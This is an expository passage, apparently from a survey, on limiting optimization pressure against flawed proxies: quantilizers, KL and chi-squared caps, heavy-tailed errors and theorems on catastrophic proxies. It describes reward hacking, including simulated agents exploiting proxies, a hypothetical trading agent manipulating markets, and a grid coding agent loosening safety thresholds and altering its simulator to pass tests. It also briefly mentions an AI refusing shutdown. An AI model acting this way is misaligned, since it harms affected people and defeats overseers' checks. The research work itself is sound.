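The trading agent could easily face a less favorable ranking. Suppose one human trade in 200 manipulates the market, for example by placing large fake orders to move the price, and these trades are the most profitable. They would then fill the top 0.5% of the ranking. A quantilizer with q = 0.01 would manipulate the market in half of its decisions, and one with q = 0.005 would do so in all of them. Both results are within the guarantee. If each manipulation does $100,000 of harm, the base cost is $500 per decision,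 and the guarantee allows $50,000 per decision at q = 0.01 and $100,000 at q = 0.005.

Raising q to 0.2 would reduce manipulation to 2.5% of decisions, but it would also allow many mediocre trades. A setting in between may or may not work well. If manipulation were the only way to make an unusual profit, profit would be a misleading proxy, like the number of trades in the earlier example, and no choice of q would help.

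An alternative rule accepts any option whose score is within, say, 10% of the best. This avoids filling the selection with mediocre options, but it is more likely to select only harmful ones. If the crash plan earns a hundred times as much as any honest trade, only that plan qualifies. A quantilizer would still include honest trades, because its cutoff depends on how common options are, not on how far apart their scores are.

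Designers can also shape the task so that safe options score well. They might ask a machine for a single paperclip, cap the score at one, and leave steel, basic tools and robot arms within reach. At least one safe plan then achieves nearly the maximum score, and many small variations on it probably do too, so a quantilizer would have plenty of harmless options near the top. This approach requires people to predict that a safe plan exists, which is easier for a paperclip than for work that nobody knows how to do.

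### When quantilizing beats imitation and maximization

Taylor's result treats the hidden error as a cost, so it applies when the proxy overstates the true value. Carey allows the proxy to understate it as well. He writes the true value of each option as its proxy score plus a hidden term, which can be positive or negative, and assumes only that this term averages at least −k over human demonstrations. The idea is that a teacher may leave something out of the instructions but must then demonstrate it properly. He compares the true value guaranteed by quantilizing, by imitating the demonstrators (the same as quantilizing with q = 1), and by maximizing the proxy.

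When the hidden term has a ceiling c, quantilizing gives the best guarantee for a given limit on the density ratio. The quantilizer's average true value is at least its average proxy score minus k/q minus c(1 − q)/q. Taylor's case has c = 0. With k = $1,000 and q = 0.1, the trading agent loses on average at most $10,000 per decision to hidden errors. If trades can also bring up to $1,000 of hidden benefit, the maximum average loss rises to $19,000. The guarantee weakens because hidden benefits in some demonstrations can offset larger harms in others.

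The ranking changes when hidden losses are limited but hidden gains are not. Suppose the hidden loss on any trade cannot exceed $20,000, and the highest-scoring trade shows a profit of $60,000. Taking that trade guarantees $40,000. Imitation guarantees the traders' average profit minus k. Carey proves that no strategy in between can guarantee more than the better of these two, so a quantilizer offers no advantage in the worst case.

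If the hidden term has no lower or upper bound, imitating the demonstrators is the only strategy with any guarantee. A few demonstrations with enormous hidden benefits could be offsetting frequent hidden losses, and any departure from the demonstrators' habits might remove the benefits but leave the losses.

A single trade probably fits the case with a ceiling, since the effects that an account balance leaves out are more likely to include a great harm to the market than a great benefit. An agent with broad freedom to act fits it less well, because its actions could have very large unmeasured effects, good or bad. The theoretical argument for quantilizers is therefore strongest for limited tasks.

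Carey also tested trained agents in three simulated tasks, giving them a flawed proxy and scoring them on a true objective that they never saw. He trained quantilizers to copy the human demonstrations that ranked highest on the proxy. He then compared these quantilizers with agents that copied all of the demonstrations and agents that used reinforcement learning to maximize the proxy.

| Task | Proxy | True objective | Demonstrations | Quantilizers compared with imitation |
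|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mountain Car | Distance to the right at each step | Reach the finish quickly | 901 | Somewhat worse |
| Hopper, a simulated robot | Average forward lean | Stay up and move forward | 3,835 | Much better at q = 0.01, otherwise similar |
| Video Pinball | Game score | Game score, minus a penalty for trapping the ball | 380 | Somewhat worse |

The maximizers all exploited the proxy. The car stayed on the right-hand hill without reaching the finish, the robot leaned forward until it fell over, and the pinball player kept the ball bouncing between two bumpers indefinitely. The quantilizers got better true scores than the maximizers in all three tasks.

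The comparison with imitation is less encouraging. Carey writes in the abstract that quantilization outperforms the baselines on these tasks, but in two of the three it did somewhat worse than copying every demonstration. It clearly succeeded only on Hopper at q = 0.01. The settings are also uncertain, because the methods section describes values of q from 0.125 to 0.5 while the results include 0.1 and 0.01.

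Video Pinball should have been the best case for the theory, because it is the only task where the hidden term has an upper limit. Yet the agents' proxy scores showed no clear trend as q fell, which suggests the intended selection hardly affected what they learned. Carey notes that his agents learned from a sample of demonstrations and only approximated a true quantilizer. The sample may have been too small, since the top 1% of 380 pinball games is about four games. The experiments support restraint over maximization when a proxy fails badly, but they give little evidence that a quantilizer improves on the people it copies.

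### Setting q from evidence about the proxy

A designer who accepts all this still has to choose q. In *Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel* (2017), Everitt, Krakovna and colleagues gave their quantilizing agent a fixed threshold and left open when an agent could adapt the threshold itself. In *Soft optimization makes the value target bigger* (2023), Gillen proposes calculating the right amount of optimization from evidence about the proxy's reliability.

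The evidence is a generalization bound, an upper limit on a learned model's average error on new data from the same source as its training data. Designers can get one by testing the model on data they held back from training and adding a margin for sampling error. They can also derive one from theory, though it may be well above the true error. Gillen cites a theoretical bound of about 16% for a classifier of handwritten digits whose true error is probably 1.8%.

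The simplest version needs only a bound k on how much the proxy overstates the true value, averaged over the base distribution. A quantilizer then achieves at least its average proxy score minus k/q. Designers can calculate this for each q and choose the best. Suppose human trades have an average profit of $5,000 with a standard deviation of $10,000, roughly normally distributed, and leave aside whatever a crash itself would earn:

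| Trades kept | Average profit | Guaranteed value if k = $1,000 | Guaranteed value if k = $100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | $5,000 | $4,000 | $4,900 |
| Top 50% | $13,000 | $11,000 | $12,800 |
| Top 20% | $19,000 | $14,000 | $18,500 |
| Top 10% | $22,500 | $12,500 | $21,500 |
| Top 2% | $29,200 | −$20,800 | $24,200 |
| Top 1% | $31,700 | −$68,300 | $21,700 |

The best of these settings keeps the top 20% with the less reliable proxy and the top 2% with a proxy ten times as reliable. The designers no longer have to guess how much pressure is safe, and they can apply more as the proxy improves.

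Gillen's own version uses more information. The agent has a probability distribution φ over possible true objectives, which describes how valuable each policy might be and how uncertain that estimate is. The quantity −log φ, evaluated at the true value, is large when the agent was confident and wrong. The generalization bound B limits the average of this quantity over ordinary policies. Gillen adds a constant C to keep the quantity from going negative and then applies the quantilizer proof, which shows that its average under a policy distribution with a largest density ratio of 1/q is at most (B + C)/q − C. For each candidate distribution, the agent considers the worst true objective that satisfies this limit, and picks the distribution whose worst case is best.

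The result is often a quantilizer, but it also cuts off the top of the ranking when the agent's estimates for the top policies are too noisy. Taylor's theorem does not assume that the agent knows how noisy its estimates are. This knowledge would help against the crash plan if the agent knew that it had never seen anything similar. Gillen thinks such knowledge is fairly easy to learn. Human values are complicated, but an agent could follow a rule as simple as being less certain the further a situation is from its training data.

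Gillen claims that an agent that knows the reliability of its goal and caps its optimization to match would "solve Goodhart's Curse". A reader of his post preferred to say that this limits the damage, since some selection for errors remains. Gillen agreed that the agent would still slightly favor policies with upward errors, but he expects this bias to stay constant as proxies and optimization improve together. The reader's description is more accurate, because the bound keeps the expected loss within a known limit but does not eliminate it. That limit may be all that designers need.

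Another reader doubted that the formal argument favors this particular cap, because almost any sensible way of restraining a policy, including the KL penalty, is optimal for some worst-case problem. The right choice depends on which worst case designers face. Gillen replied that his version addresses the right worst case, the selection of upward errors in the proxy, and that its bound has an intuitive meaning and does not have to be guessed.

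The bound has to come from data, however, and rare disasters seldom appear in it. Suppose the designers examine 10,000 human trades and find no crash. They can say with 95% confidence only that crashes occur in fewer than about three trades in 10,000. At a billion dollars per crash, k could be as high as $300,000, and every guarantee in the table would be negative. Showing that k is at most $1,000 would take about three million trades without a crash. Trading may have records on that scale, but few other jobs do.

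Gillen himself acknowledges that people can supply training data only for outcomes they can evaluate, and that a generalization bound gives little information about situations that never occur in the training distribution. He also expects the method to strongly limit capabilities until designers have much better ways to teach an AI what people value, because it allows heavy optimization only when the agent is very certain about its goal.

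## Theorems on how much optimization a flawed objective can bear

A quantilizer's guarantee limits harm at a chosen level of optimization pressure. It does not show whether optimizing a flawed proxy must eventually become harmful, or whether some amount of pressure always does some good. Since 2020, researchers have proved theorems on both questions using simplified models. The theorems mostly support using a cap, but they are much less useful for deciding where to set it.

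### When a proxy leaves something out

In *Consequences of Misaligned AI* (2020), Simon Zhuang and Dylan Hadfield-Menell modeled a proxy that omits some of what people value. In their model, a state of the world is a list of numbers, one for each feature people care about, and more of any feature is better. The true objective depends on every feature, but the proxy depends on only some. Each feature has a lowest possible level, and resources are limited, so beyond some point more of one feature means less of another. Neth restates this model in *Against Proxy Optimization* and disputes the conditions under which it predicts harm.

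In this model, an optimizer that maximizes the proxy drives every omitted feature to its lowest level. If an omitted feature were above its minimum, the optimizer could reduce it and use the freed resources to increase a feature the proxy includes.

In Neth's example, people value happiness x and beauty y equally, so the true value is x + y. Neither can fall below zero, and resources allow only states where 2ˣ + 2ʸ is at most 20. The best state has about 3.32 of each and is worth 6.64. Maximizing a proxy that counts only happiness yields about 4.25 units of happiness and no beauty, for a true value of 4.25. That is worse than starting with three units of each, worth 6, but slightly better than starting with two of each, worth 4.

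In the same example, suppose the optimizer starts with two units each of happiness and beauty and uses up spare resources before it cuts any beauty. Happiness rises to 4 while beauty stays at 2, so the true value rises from 4 to 6. Gaining the last quarter of a unit of happiness then requires giving up both units of beauty, and the true value drops to 4.25. A cap that stopped the optimizer when happiness reached 4 would keep the true value at 6.

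Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell showed that harm follows from a condition called Compactness. Roughly, it requires that anyone who keeps changing the world in one direction must eventually either run out of resources or push the true value below any level fixed in advance. If this condition holds and some omitted feature can go low enough, the true value eventually falls below any such level.

Neth thinks this condition is too weak because the harm depends on how low the omitted feature can go. In the example, the poorer world still gains because beauty stops at zero. Neth also thinks the condition is too strong, since it excludes any true objective with a limit on how bad things can get. Neth adds such a limit by passing x + y through a function that levels off at both ends. Compactness then fails, but the ranking of states stays the same and the proxy leads to the same corner.

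Neth proposes two other conditions. Minimal Balance holds if every best state has some omitted feature above its minimum. Full optimization of the proxy then does not reach a best state, though it may still improve on the starting point. Actual Balance holds if some omitted feature is currently above its minimum and every possible state with that feature at its minimum is worse than the current one. Full optimization then leaves people worse off than before. The world with three units of each satisfies Actual Balance, because no state without beauty is worth more than 4.25, while the world with two of each satisfies only Minimal Balance.

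Actual Balance seems plausible for the trading agent, because markets work tolerably well now and a ruined market would be worse than today's no matter how much the agent had earned. The result therefore gives designers a reason to stop short of the maximum, but it concerns only where optimization ends. It doesn't estimate how long the true value keeps rising first, and Neth adds that the value may fall from the start.

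### How much information a safe objective needs

If omissions are dangerous, designers could try to specify more of what they want. In *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*, Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026) calculated how much designers would have to specify in objectives that score only outcomes, which the paper calls consequentialist. Such an objective lets a designer reward an AI for curing cancer without knowing how to cure it, but also leaves the AI free to use any means.

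An uninformed policy contains no information about the environment or about what the designers want. A robot controlled by an untrained neural network, for example, will probably fall over and lie there, which is useless but harmless. Marklund and colleagues call the highest expected true value such a policy can achieve the contemporary value, because it is roughly the value the designers have before they deploy any AI.

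An uninformed objective contains just as little information, but a capable agent pursues it with full knowledge of the environment. A superintelligent robot that maximized a random function of its camera images would rearrange the world into whatever scored highest. The primordial value is the expected true value under the best uninformed objective, and Marklund and colleagues expect it to be far below the contemporary value.

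A random objective is much worse than a random policy. Nearly all random policies lead to the same few dull outcomes, because achieving anything unusual takes skill. An agent with a random objective has that skill, so it can end up at any outcome within its reach, and most of those look nothing like a world people would want. Marklund and colleagues set a safety threshold somewhere between the two values and call anything below it catastrophic, so how bad a catastrophe is depends on where the threshold lies.

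They give the example of a coding agent that maintains the software for an energy grid. If the agent does nothing, the utility company keeps its present level of service. Suppose the agent's proxy counts outages and checks whether the code passes simulation tests. Most outages are protective shutdowns triggered when a sensor reading crosses a safety threshold. A capable agent could loosen those thresholds to reduce the count and alter the simulator so that its code still passes, which would create a serious risk of a large blackout. The designers could rule out this trick once they had thought of it, but there are too many others to list.

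The theorem assumes that designers fix the proxy beforehand and that the agent then learns the environment and maximizes the proxy. To keep the expected true value at or above a threshold v, the proxy must carry at least this much information about the true objective:

bits ≥ (1/p) · D(v ‖ u)

Here u is the primordial value plus half its standard deviation. D(v ‖ u) is the KL divergence between two biased coins that land heads with probabilities v and u. The attainability p is the chance that a fully informed agent could bring about a given outcome, averaged over the environments the designers consider possible. If this chance differs between outcomes, p is the highest one. Any message from which someone could construct the proxy, including a set of training data, must be at least the given number of bits long.

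A toy case shows where the formula comes from. Every outcome is either safe or unsafe, and only a small fraction s are safe. Policies are more often safe than outcomes are, so a random policy does better than a random objective. Each outcome is attainable with probability p, but the designers have to rank the outcomes before anyone knows which are attainable.

Suppose the outcomes are sorted at random into 1/p groups, only one of which will turn out to be attainable. The agent will pick the top-ranked outcome in that group, so the designers need a safe outcome at the top of almost every group. Without any information, the top outcome in a group is safe with probability s. Raising that probability to v takes at least D(v ‖ s) bits. Knowing which outcomes are safe in one group reveals nothing about the others, so the designers have to supply this information for all 1/p groups.

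Suppose one outcome in a million is safe and the designers want a 90% chance of a safe result. Each group then takes about 17.5 bits. If each outcome has a one-in-a-million chance of being attainable, the total is 17.5 million bits, or about two megabytes. If the chance is one in a trillion, the total is about two terabytes.

The theorem's strength therefore depends on its inputs, which Marklund and colleagues think are enormous in realistic cases. They suggest that specifying a single outcome for the coding agent might take terabytes of data, and that a plan covering enough contingencies would need millions or billions of outcomes. The terabyte figure looks like an overestimate, because D depends on how rare safe outcomes are, not on the length of a complete description. Most details in a server log don't affect whether the grid stays up.

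The assumption that outcomes have independent values is a greater limitation. If values are independent, learning that one outcome is good reveals nothing about any other, but people and trained networks both generalize from some outcomes to others. Marklund and colleagues therefore prove a second version, in which outcomes fall into known groups and all outcomes in a group have the same value. The formula is the same, except that p is the chance of reaching a group.

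They argue that generalization probably won't help much, because similar outcomes should be about equally attainable, so a group would be as hard to reach as any one of its members. That is reasonable for a group of nearly identical server logs, but less so for one like "the grid runs all year without a blackout", which some policy could probably reach in almost any environment. If designers could teach an agent to recognize groups that broad, p would be close to 1 and the bound in the example would fall to about 17.5 bits.

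The theorem also covers only objectives that designers fix in advance. Marklund and colleagues suggest that an agent could keep learning about preferences as it works, for instance by asking about outcomes it is unsure of. They leave open the question of when systems with frozen parameters are safe.

### Some limited pressure beats none

Another result in the same paper, which Marklund and colleagues call Goldilocks' Law, is more favorable to a cap. The base distribution is now an even mixture of the best uninformed policies. The agent chooses the best new mixture under the KL penalty described earlier, and the optimization pressure λ equals 1/β.

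The theorem holds for any limit on how much information the designers can convey. Within that limit, some proxy and some λ above zero give an expected true value higher than the contemporary value. The main condition is that the base policies are not always equally good.

The proof constructs a suitable proxy by multiplying the true objective by a small number η and adding independent random noise. A small η means the proxy carries little information. At λ = 0, the expected true value rises with λ at a rate equal to η times the average variance of true value among the base policies. This rate is positive, so a small enough amount of pressure must help.

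This proves that a suitable proxy and a suitable pressure exist, but it doesn't show how to find them or how large the gain is. The proof constructs the proxy from the true objective, which designers cannot write down, and gives it errors that are not biased toward any outcome. A real proxy may have systematic errors. With a misleading proxy, such as the number of trades, the expected true value would initially fall as λ increases. The gain may also be tiny. If η is 0.01 and the base policies' true values have a standard deviation of 0.1, the expected true value at first rises by only 0.0001 per unit of λ, on a scale from −1 to 1.

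An invented example shows how the true value can rise and then fall. Suppose half of a trading agent's base options have a true value of 0.5 and half have 0.7, except for one option in 10,000 that crashes the market and has a value of −1. The proxy scores them 0, 1 and 3. The agent multiplies each option's base probability by exp(λ × score) and rescales:

| Pressure λ | Chance of a crash | Average true value |
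|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.01% | 0.60 |
| 1 | 0.1% | 0.64 |
| 2 | 1% | 0.66 |
| 3 | 7% | 0.57 |
| 4 | 37% | 0.07 |
| 5 | 81% | −0.68 |

The best pressure is close to 2, where the agent gains about 0.06 over no selection. If the crash plan were ten times as common in the base, the best pressure would be about 1, and λ = 2 would lower the average to 0.53, which is worse than no selection. So designers who underestimated how common a very rare option is could choose a pressure that gives worse results than no selection at all.

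### Catastrophic proxies that pass strict tests

*Fragility of Value under Imperfect Alignment* (Cross, Cymbalista and colleagues, 2026) shows that even strict tests of a proxy can fail to ensure that it is safe without a limit on optimization pressure. In the paper's model, researchers train an agent until its values are similar enough to human values by some standard, then deploy it to optimize the world.

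They define an optimizer as any rule that takes a base distribution over states of the world, a target to maximize and a level of power k, and returns a new distribution. At zero power, the rule returns the base distribution unchanged. As power grows, the average target score never falls. As power grows without limit, the average approaches the highest possible score, and nearly all the probability moves to states that score close to it. The exponential weighting in the last example is an optimizer in this sense, with λ as the power.

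A proxy is catastrophic if average human value falls to the worst possible level as power grows without limit, for every base distribution and every optimizer of this kind. Cross and colleagues also define a partial catastrophe, in which human value ends up at or below some chosen level η. Both definitions concern the limit as power grows, so they imply nothing about any particular finite level of power.

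They apply these definitions in three frameworks. The simplest has a finite number of states, and the test allows the agent to disagree with people about a fraction β of them. If people regard no state as perfect, a catastrophic proxy can pass whenever β allows even one disagreement. It matches human values everywhere except at the worst state, which it scores highest. If people regard some states as perfect, a catastrophic proxy generally has to be wrong about all of those too, so a somewhat looser test will still exclude it.

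Cross and colleagues illustrate this with a railway junction where an agent controls two switches. People most want both trains to go straight. An unnecessary turn delays a train, and if both trains turn, they crash.

| Switches | Human value | Catastrophic proxy |
|---|---|---|
| Both trains go straight | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| Only train 2 turns | 0.7 | 0.7 |
| Only train 1 turns | 0.4 | 0.4 |
| Both trains turn and crash | 0.0 | 1.0 |

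The proxy is wrong about one state in four, so it passes any test with β of at least 1/4. Each additional switch doubles the number of states, so 20 switches give over a million, and a test would have to rule out even a single error among them.

Whether a cap helps here depends on the base distribution, which makes no difference in the limit. Suppose a quantilizer keeps the top half of options and its base treats all four states as equally likely. It then picks a crash or the best state with equal probability, for an average human value of 0.45, compared with 0.5 for the base. Now suppose the base is the behavior of human signal operators. They send both trains straight 60% of the time, turn only train 2 25% of the time and turn only train 1 15% of the time, and they cause a crash once in a million decisions. With this base, the same quantilizer almost always sends both trains straight. Its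 average is about 0.9, compared with 0.775 for the operators, and it causes a crash twice in a million decisions.

The continuous framework describes a world by quantities that vary smoothly, such as the positions of atoms. Values run from 0 to 1, and the test requires that the agent and people disagree by more than α with a probability below β. Cross and colleagues prove that a catastrophic proxy can pass however small α and β are. The proxy follows human values almost everywhere but has a spike at the worst state, and it passes the test if the spike is thin enough.

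The test is much more useful if the system has a cap. Suppose a quantilizer's base distribution is the one the researchers used for testing. Large disagreements have a probability below β in the base distribution, so by Taylor's inequality their probability under the quantilizer is below β/q. In each of them, human value falls short of the proxy score by at most 1. The average human value is therefore at least the average proxy score minus α minus β/q. With α = 0.01, β = 0.001 and q = 0.05, the average shortfall is at most 0.03. Cross and colleagues recommend designs such as quantilizers rather than relying solely on training before deployment.

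Their third framework builds on Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's model. Cross and colleagues study proxies that count every feature but may weigh them wrongly, a problem Neth had pointed out. The proxy and human values both increase with every feature, but they may make different tradeoffs. If people assign a value of η or less to some state where no feature can rise unless another falls, then some proxy of this kind leads to that state and causes a partial catastrophe. For example, a restaurant agent trained to care about both meals served and customer satisfaction could sacrifice satisfaction completely.

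How wrong the tradeoff has to be depends on the case. In the happiness and beauty example, optimizing a proxy that gives happiness twice the weight of beauty leads to a state worth 6.47, close to the best possible 6.64. Optimization eliminates beauty only if the proxy gives happiness at least 19 times the weight of beauty.

The theorems show that catastrophic proxies exist, not that training is likely to produce them. Cross and colleagues say the proxy with a spike is not particularly natural, and they expect the most natural proxies that pass a strict test to be well aligned with people. Estimating the risk would require a probability distribution over the proxies training might produce, and their model does not include one.

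### Can designers know the safe level beforehand?

*Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning* (Karwowski, Bai and colleagues, 2023) proposes a rule for stopping training before the true reward can fall. It represents a policy by how often the policy takes each action in each situation, giving less weight to later steps. These frequencies are the coordinates of a point, and the points for all policies form a solid with flat faces. A reward function corresponds to a direction in the same space, and a policy earns more reward the further its point lies in that direction. The angle between the proxy's direction and the true reward's measures how wrong the proxy is.

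Training starts inside the solid and moves in the proxy's direction. As long as the angle between that direction and the true reward's is less than 90 degrees, the true reward rises as well. When training reaches a face, it can't go straight on, so it slides along the face in whatever direction still raises the proxy. With each turn its path departs further from the proxy's direction, and eventually the true reward may start to fall.

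Suppose the designers know that the angle between the proxy and the true reward is at most θ. If training moves at an angle φ to the proxy's direction, the true reward's direction could be as much as φ + θ away from the path, and the true reward might be falling once that sum exceeds 90 degrees. Designers can work out φ because the proxy's gain per unit of distance is proportional to cos φ. The sum exceeds 90 degrees exactly when cos φ is less than sin θ, so they should stop when the proxy's rate of gain falls below sin θ times its maximum. That threshold is 17% of the maximum rate when θ is 10 degrees, and half when θ is 30 degrees.

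Karwowski and colleagues tested 30,400 combinations of small simulated environments, rewards and settings. In 19.3% of them, the true reward peaked and then fell as optimization pressure increased. Given the correct angle, the stopping rule prevented every such fall, but it lost between 10% and 44% of the reward on average, depending on the environment. The rule stops as soon as any true reward within the angle could fall, even if most of them would still be rising. In the four-fifths of cases where the true reward never fell, stopping early could only lose reward.

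Designers who overestimate the angle stop optimizing too soon but remain safe, while underestimating it may, in the worst case, be as bad as having no stopping rule. Karwowski and colleagues suggest estimating the angle from the amount of data used to learn the proxy, or from expert judgments of the true reward.

*Take Goodhart Seriously* (Maier, Maier and David, 2025) argues that nobody can tell in advance at what point more optimization becomes harmful for general-purpose AI. Designers cannot fully express what they want as a formula, and training on limited data does not produce a model that perfectly satisfies even the formula they write. Whether strong optimization then does harm depends on how often the resulting errors are extreme. The paper holds that this frequency is unknowable because the true goal has no mathematical expression.

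That last step is too quick, since experts can judge individual cases without a formula for the true goal. But they can miss a few extreme errors. Suppose the true reward is either 1 or −1 in each of a million situations, and the proxy is correct in all but one, which it overrates by 100. If we ignore limits on which policies are possible, the angle is about 6 degrees. An expert who checked 10,000 situations at random would have a 99% chance of missing the error and estimating the angle at zero. The stopping rule would then let training continue to the proxy's maximum. Maier and colleagues are therefore probably right about systems that act in a very wide range of situations, while the stopping rule is better suited to narrow tasks where experts can check nearly everything.

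They conclude that developers need to limit optimization, and suggest either stopping training early to leave a safety margin or restricting the model's capacity. But developers can't tell whether a margin is large enough unless they know where the breaking point is.

Designers can avoid this problem because they only need a level of optimization safely below the point where the objective fails, and don't have to locate that point. A quantilizer's guarantee provides such a level for a single decision if designers can reliably estimate the expected harm of the base distribution, though the level may be far more cautious than necessary.

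Neth considers finding the level of optimization by trial and error. Designers would optimize a proxy for a while, stop if things seemed to be getting worse, build a better proxy and start again. They would need to know only whether the true value was rising or falling. Neth acknowledges that the true value might fall immediately, and that an AI system might not let people switch it off.

Setting the limit by trial also causes some of the harm that designers want to avoid. In the example with exponential weighting, they would see the average true value drop from 0.66 to 0.57 only by running a policy that crashes the market in 7% of its decisions. Trial may be acceptable when mistakes are small and reversible, as when a university department rewards publication counts and notices that its research is getting worse. If a single mistake could ruin a market, designers would have to set the limit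 before deploying the agent, using what they knew about the base.

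## Which limit protects against proxy failure: theory and experiments on language models

Designers who set a limit before deployment also have to decide what the limit applies to. A quantilizer limits the largest density ratio, while the KL penalty used in training language models limits only the average logarithm of that ratio. Some researchers prefer the chi-squared divergence, which is the average ratio under the new policy, minus one:

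χ²(π ‖ π₀) = Σ π(a) · π(a)/π₀(a) − 1

### One disaster under three caps

Suppose again that human traders come up with the market-crash plan once in a hundred million decisions, and that a crash does a billion dollars of damage. A quantilizer that keeps the top 1% has a largest density ratio of 100, a chi-squared divergence of 99 and a KL divergence of 4.6 nats. Now suppose the designers build three agents and hold each of them to just one of these values. The worst that each agent could do is very different:

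| Cap | Highest chance of a crash per decision | Expected damage per decision |
|---|---|---|
| Density ratio of at most 100 | 1 in a million | $1,000 |
| Chi-squared of at most 99 | 1 in a thousand | $1 million |
| KL of at most 4.6 nats | 28% | $280 million |

The KL cap is weak here because of the logarithm. An agent that crashes the market in 28% of its decisions chooses that plan 28 million times as often as the base does, but the logarithm of 28 million is only about 17. Averaged over all decisions, this adds about 4.8 nats to the KL divergence, and choosing everything else a little less often than the base does subtracts about 0.2. The chi-squared divergence uses the ratio itself instead of its logarithm, so the same policy would score about 8 million.

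The caps also differ in what designers must know about the harm. They need only the average harm under the base for a density-ratio cap, but they need the harm's standard deviation under the base for a chi-squared cap. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, the average harm can rise by at most this standard deviation times √χ². For the crash plan, the standard deviation is $100,000 and √99 is about 10, which gives the million dollars in the table. A KL cap gives a useful bound only if very large harms are exponentially rare in the base.

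These are worst cases, and an agent trained with a KL penalty may do better. The best policy under the penalty uses the exp(r/β) weighting described earlier. *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference* (2022) derives this weighting by treating the base as a prior and the reward as evidence. If all proxy scores lie within a range of width R, no density ratio can exceed exp(R/β). A bounded proxy therefore turns the KL penalty into a density-ratio cap, though a loose one. With R = 10 and β = 1, the cap is about 22,000. The ratio is unbounded if the scores have no upper limit.

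### When the proxy's errors have heavy tails

How much these differences matter depends on how often the proxy makes very large errors. An error is light-tailed if the chance that it exceeds x shrinks at least exponentially as x grows, as with a normal distribution. It is heavy-tailed if that chance shrinks more slowly than any exponential. Under a power law, for example, doubling x might divide the chance by eight, however large x is.

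El-Mhamdi and Hoang model the proxy score as the true value plus an independent error, and study what happens as they keep a smaller and smaller top fraction of options. In an invented example of their setup, true values are spread evenly between 0 and 1 and the error has a standard deviation of 0.087, so the proxy's correlation with the true value is 0.96. The error follows an exponential distribution in one column and a power law in the other, where an error twice as large is one-eighth as likely.

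| Options kept | Average true value, exponential error | Average true value, power-law error |
|---|---|---|
| All | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Top 15% | 0.90 | 0.91 |
| Top 5% | 0.91 | 0.92 |
| Top 1.2% | 0.91 | 0.86 |
| Top 0.18% | 0.91 | 0.75 |
| Top one in a million | 0.91 | 0.52 |

With exponential error, more selection stops helping but does no harm, whereas with power-law error it erases nearly all of the gain. A designer who tested both proxies at the top 5% would slightly prefer the one with power-law error, which fails under stronger selection.

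The decline comes from how far large errors overshoot. Exponential errors that exceed a given level do so by the same average amount, whatever the level. With power-law errors, the average overshoot is proportional to the level, and in this example it is half the level. Suppose the cutoff score is 3. A worthless option needs an error of at least 3 to pass, and those that pass overshoot by 1.5 on average. An option worth 1 needs an error of only 2, so the average overshoot is 1. The worthless options that pass therefore average 4.5 on the proxy, while the best options that pass average only 4, so a higher score among the survivors indicates a worse option.

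El-Mhamdi and Hoang's results suggest a rule of thumb: if a proxy has correlation ρ with the true value, selection should go no further than roughly the top √(1/ρ² − 1) of options. That is about half of the options for a correlation of 0.9, and 14% for 0.99. Keeping only the top 1% would require a correlation of 0.99995. The rule can be far too strict. In the table, it would limit selection to the top 30%, although the results in the power-law column keep improving until about the top 8%. In one of El-Mhamdi and Hoang's cases, where the true value also followed a power law, the decline began only around the top one in four million, while the rule would have limited selection to the top one in 256.

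If the error is independent of the true value, a quantilizer can lose its advantage over the base but cannot do worse than it, because a better option is always more likely to pass the cutoff. Without independence, it can do worse. El-Mhamdi and Hoang construct a case in which the error has mean zero and the same variance at every true value, but a heavier tail for worse options. In this case, the average true value falls without limit as selection gets stronger.

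El-Mhamdi and Hoang also simulated a recommender system with a measure that underestimated how far past recommendations would shift a user's declared tastes. Across 100,000 candidate algorithms, the measure had a correlation of 0.8 with the true objective. The candidate that scored best on the measure had a true score of 986, while the highest true score available was 56,539. They call the example suggestive but not compelling, but it shows how a feedback loop can produce very large errors in a proxy that looks good on average.

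### A KL cap under heavy-tailed error

Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Catastrophic Goodhart*, proved that under heavy-tailed error a KL cap may fail however strict it is. They pick a high error level t and raise the total probability of outputs with errors above t to c/t. Each of these outputs has an error of at least t, so together they add at least c to the average proxy score. The KL divergence is roughly c/t times the logarithm of the density ratio. For a heavy-tailed error that logarithm grows more slowly than t, so the divergence shrinks towards zero as t rises.

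Take c = 10 and an error that exceeds t with probability 1/t³:

| Error level t | Outputs above t in the base | Outputs above t afterwards | Rise in average proxy score | KL divergence, in nats |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1 in a million | 1 in 10 | 15 | 1.06 |
| 1,000 | 1 in a billion | 1 in 100 | 15 | 0.15 |
| 10,000 | 1 in a trillion | 1 in 1,000 | 15 | 0.02 |
| 1,000,000 | 1 in a quintillion | 1 in 100,000 | 15 | 0.0003 |

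With a normally distributed error of the same standard deviation, the same rise would cost 150 nats.

The rise is all error, and the average true value stays where it was in the base. Kwa and colleagues use "catastrophic" to mean this lack of improvement. The result could be much worse if the outputs with the largest errors are also the harmful ones, as with the crash plan. Tightening the KL cap doesn't help, since a policy of this kind exists at every level above zero. A quantilizer also loses its gain under extreme selection, as Kwa and colleagues proved for the closely related rule of accepting anything above a threshold. But raising q always lowers the limit on how often any one output can appear.

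The KL penalty works well if the errors are light-tailed and independent of the true value. Suppose the error and the true value are both normal with a standard deviation of 1. A policy with penalty β then gains 1/β in average true value at a KL divergence of 1/β², so the gain is 1 at one nat and 3 at nine nats. Kwa and colleagues proved more generally that the average true value grows without limit as the penalty weakens, provided the true value has no upper bound under the base model.

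This result also requires the proxy's error to be independent of the true value. In one of their examples, the true value is normally distributed, and the proxy makes errors only on options whose true value is between −1 and 1. These errors are light-tailed and average zero. Strong selection then picks almost only mediocre options with large positive errors, so the average true value returns to zero. *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law* (2025) gives a version of the theory that doesn't assume independence.

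The theorem on heavy tails shows that bad policies exist, but training might not find them. Kwa and colleagues still expect a capped policy to drift toward them. To make larger errors under a fixed KL limit, a policy must either exploit the proxy less often or give up some quality, and once the errors are large, giving up quality lowers its score less. Their argument rests on a toy model, and they also say that the outcome depends on the details of training.

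They looked for heavy tails in two open reward models, one with 1.4 billion parameters and one with 7 billion. The scores of 30,000 random strings, and of 16,000 texts written by a language model, looked mostly light-tailed. A search for strings with extreme scores found little to exploit. Using the best string in 1% of answers would have required more than 13 nats of KL divergence and raised the average score by less than 0.03. But the search covered only a tiny part of the possible strings, and light-tailed scores suggest, but don't prove, that the errors are light-tailed.

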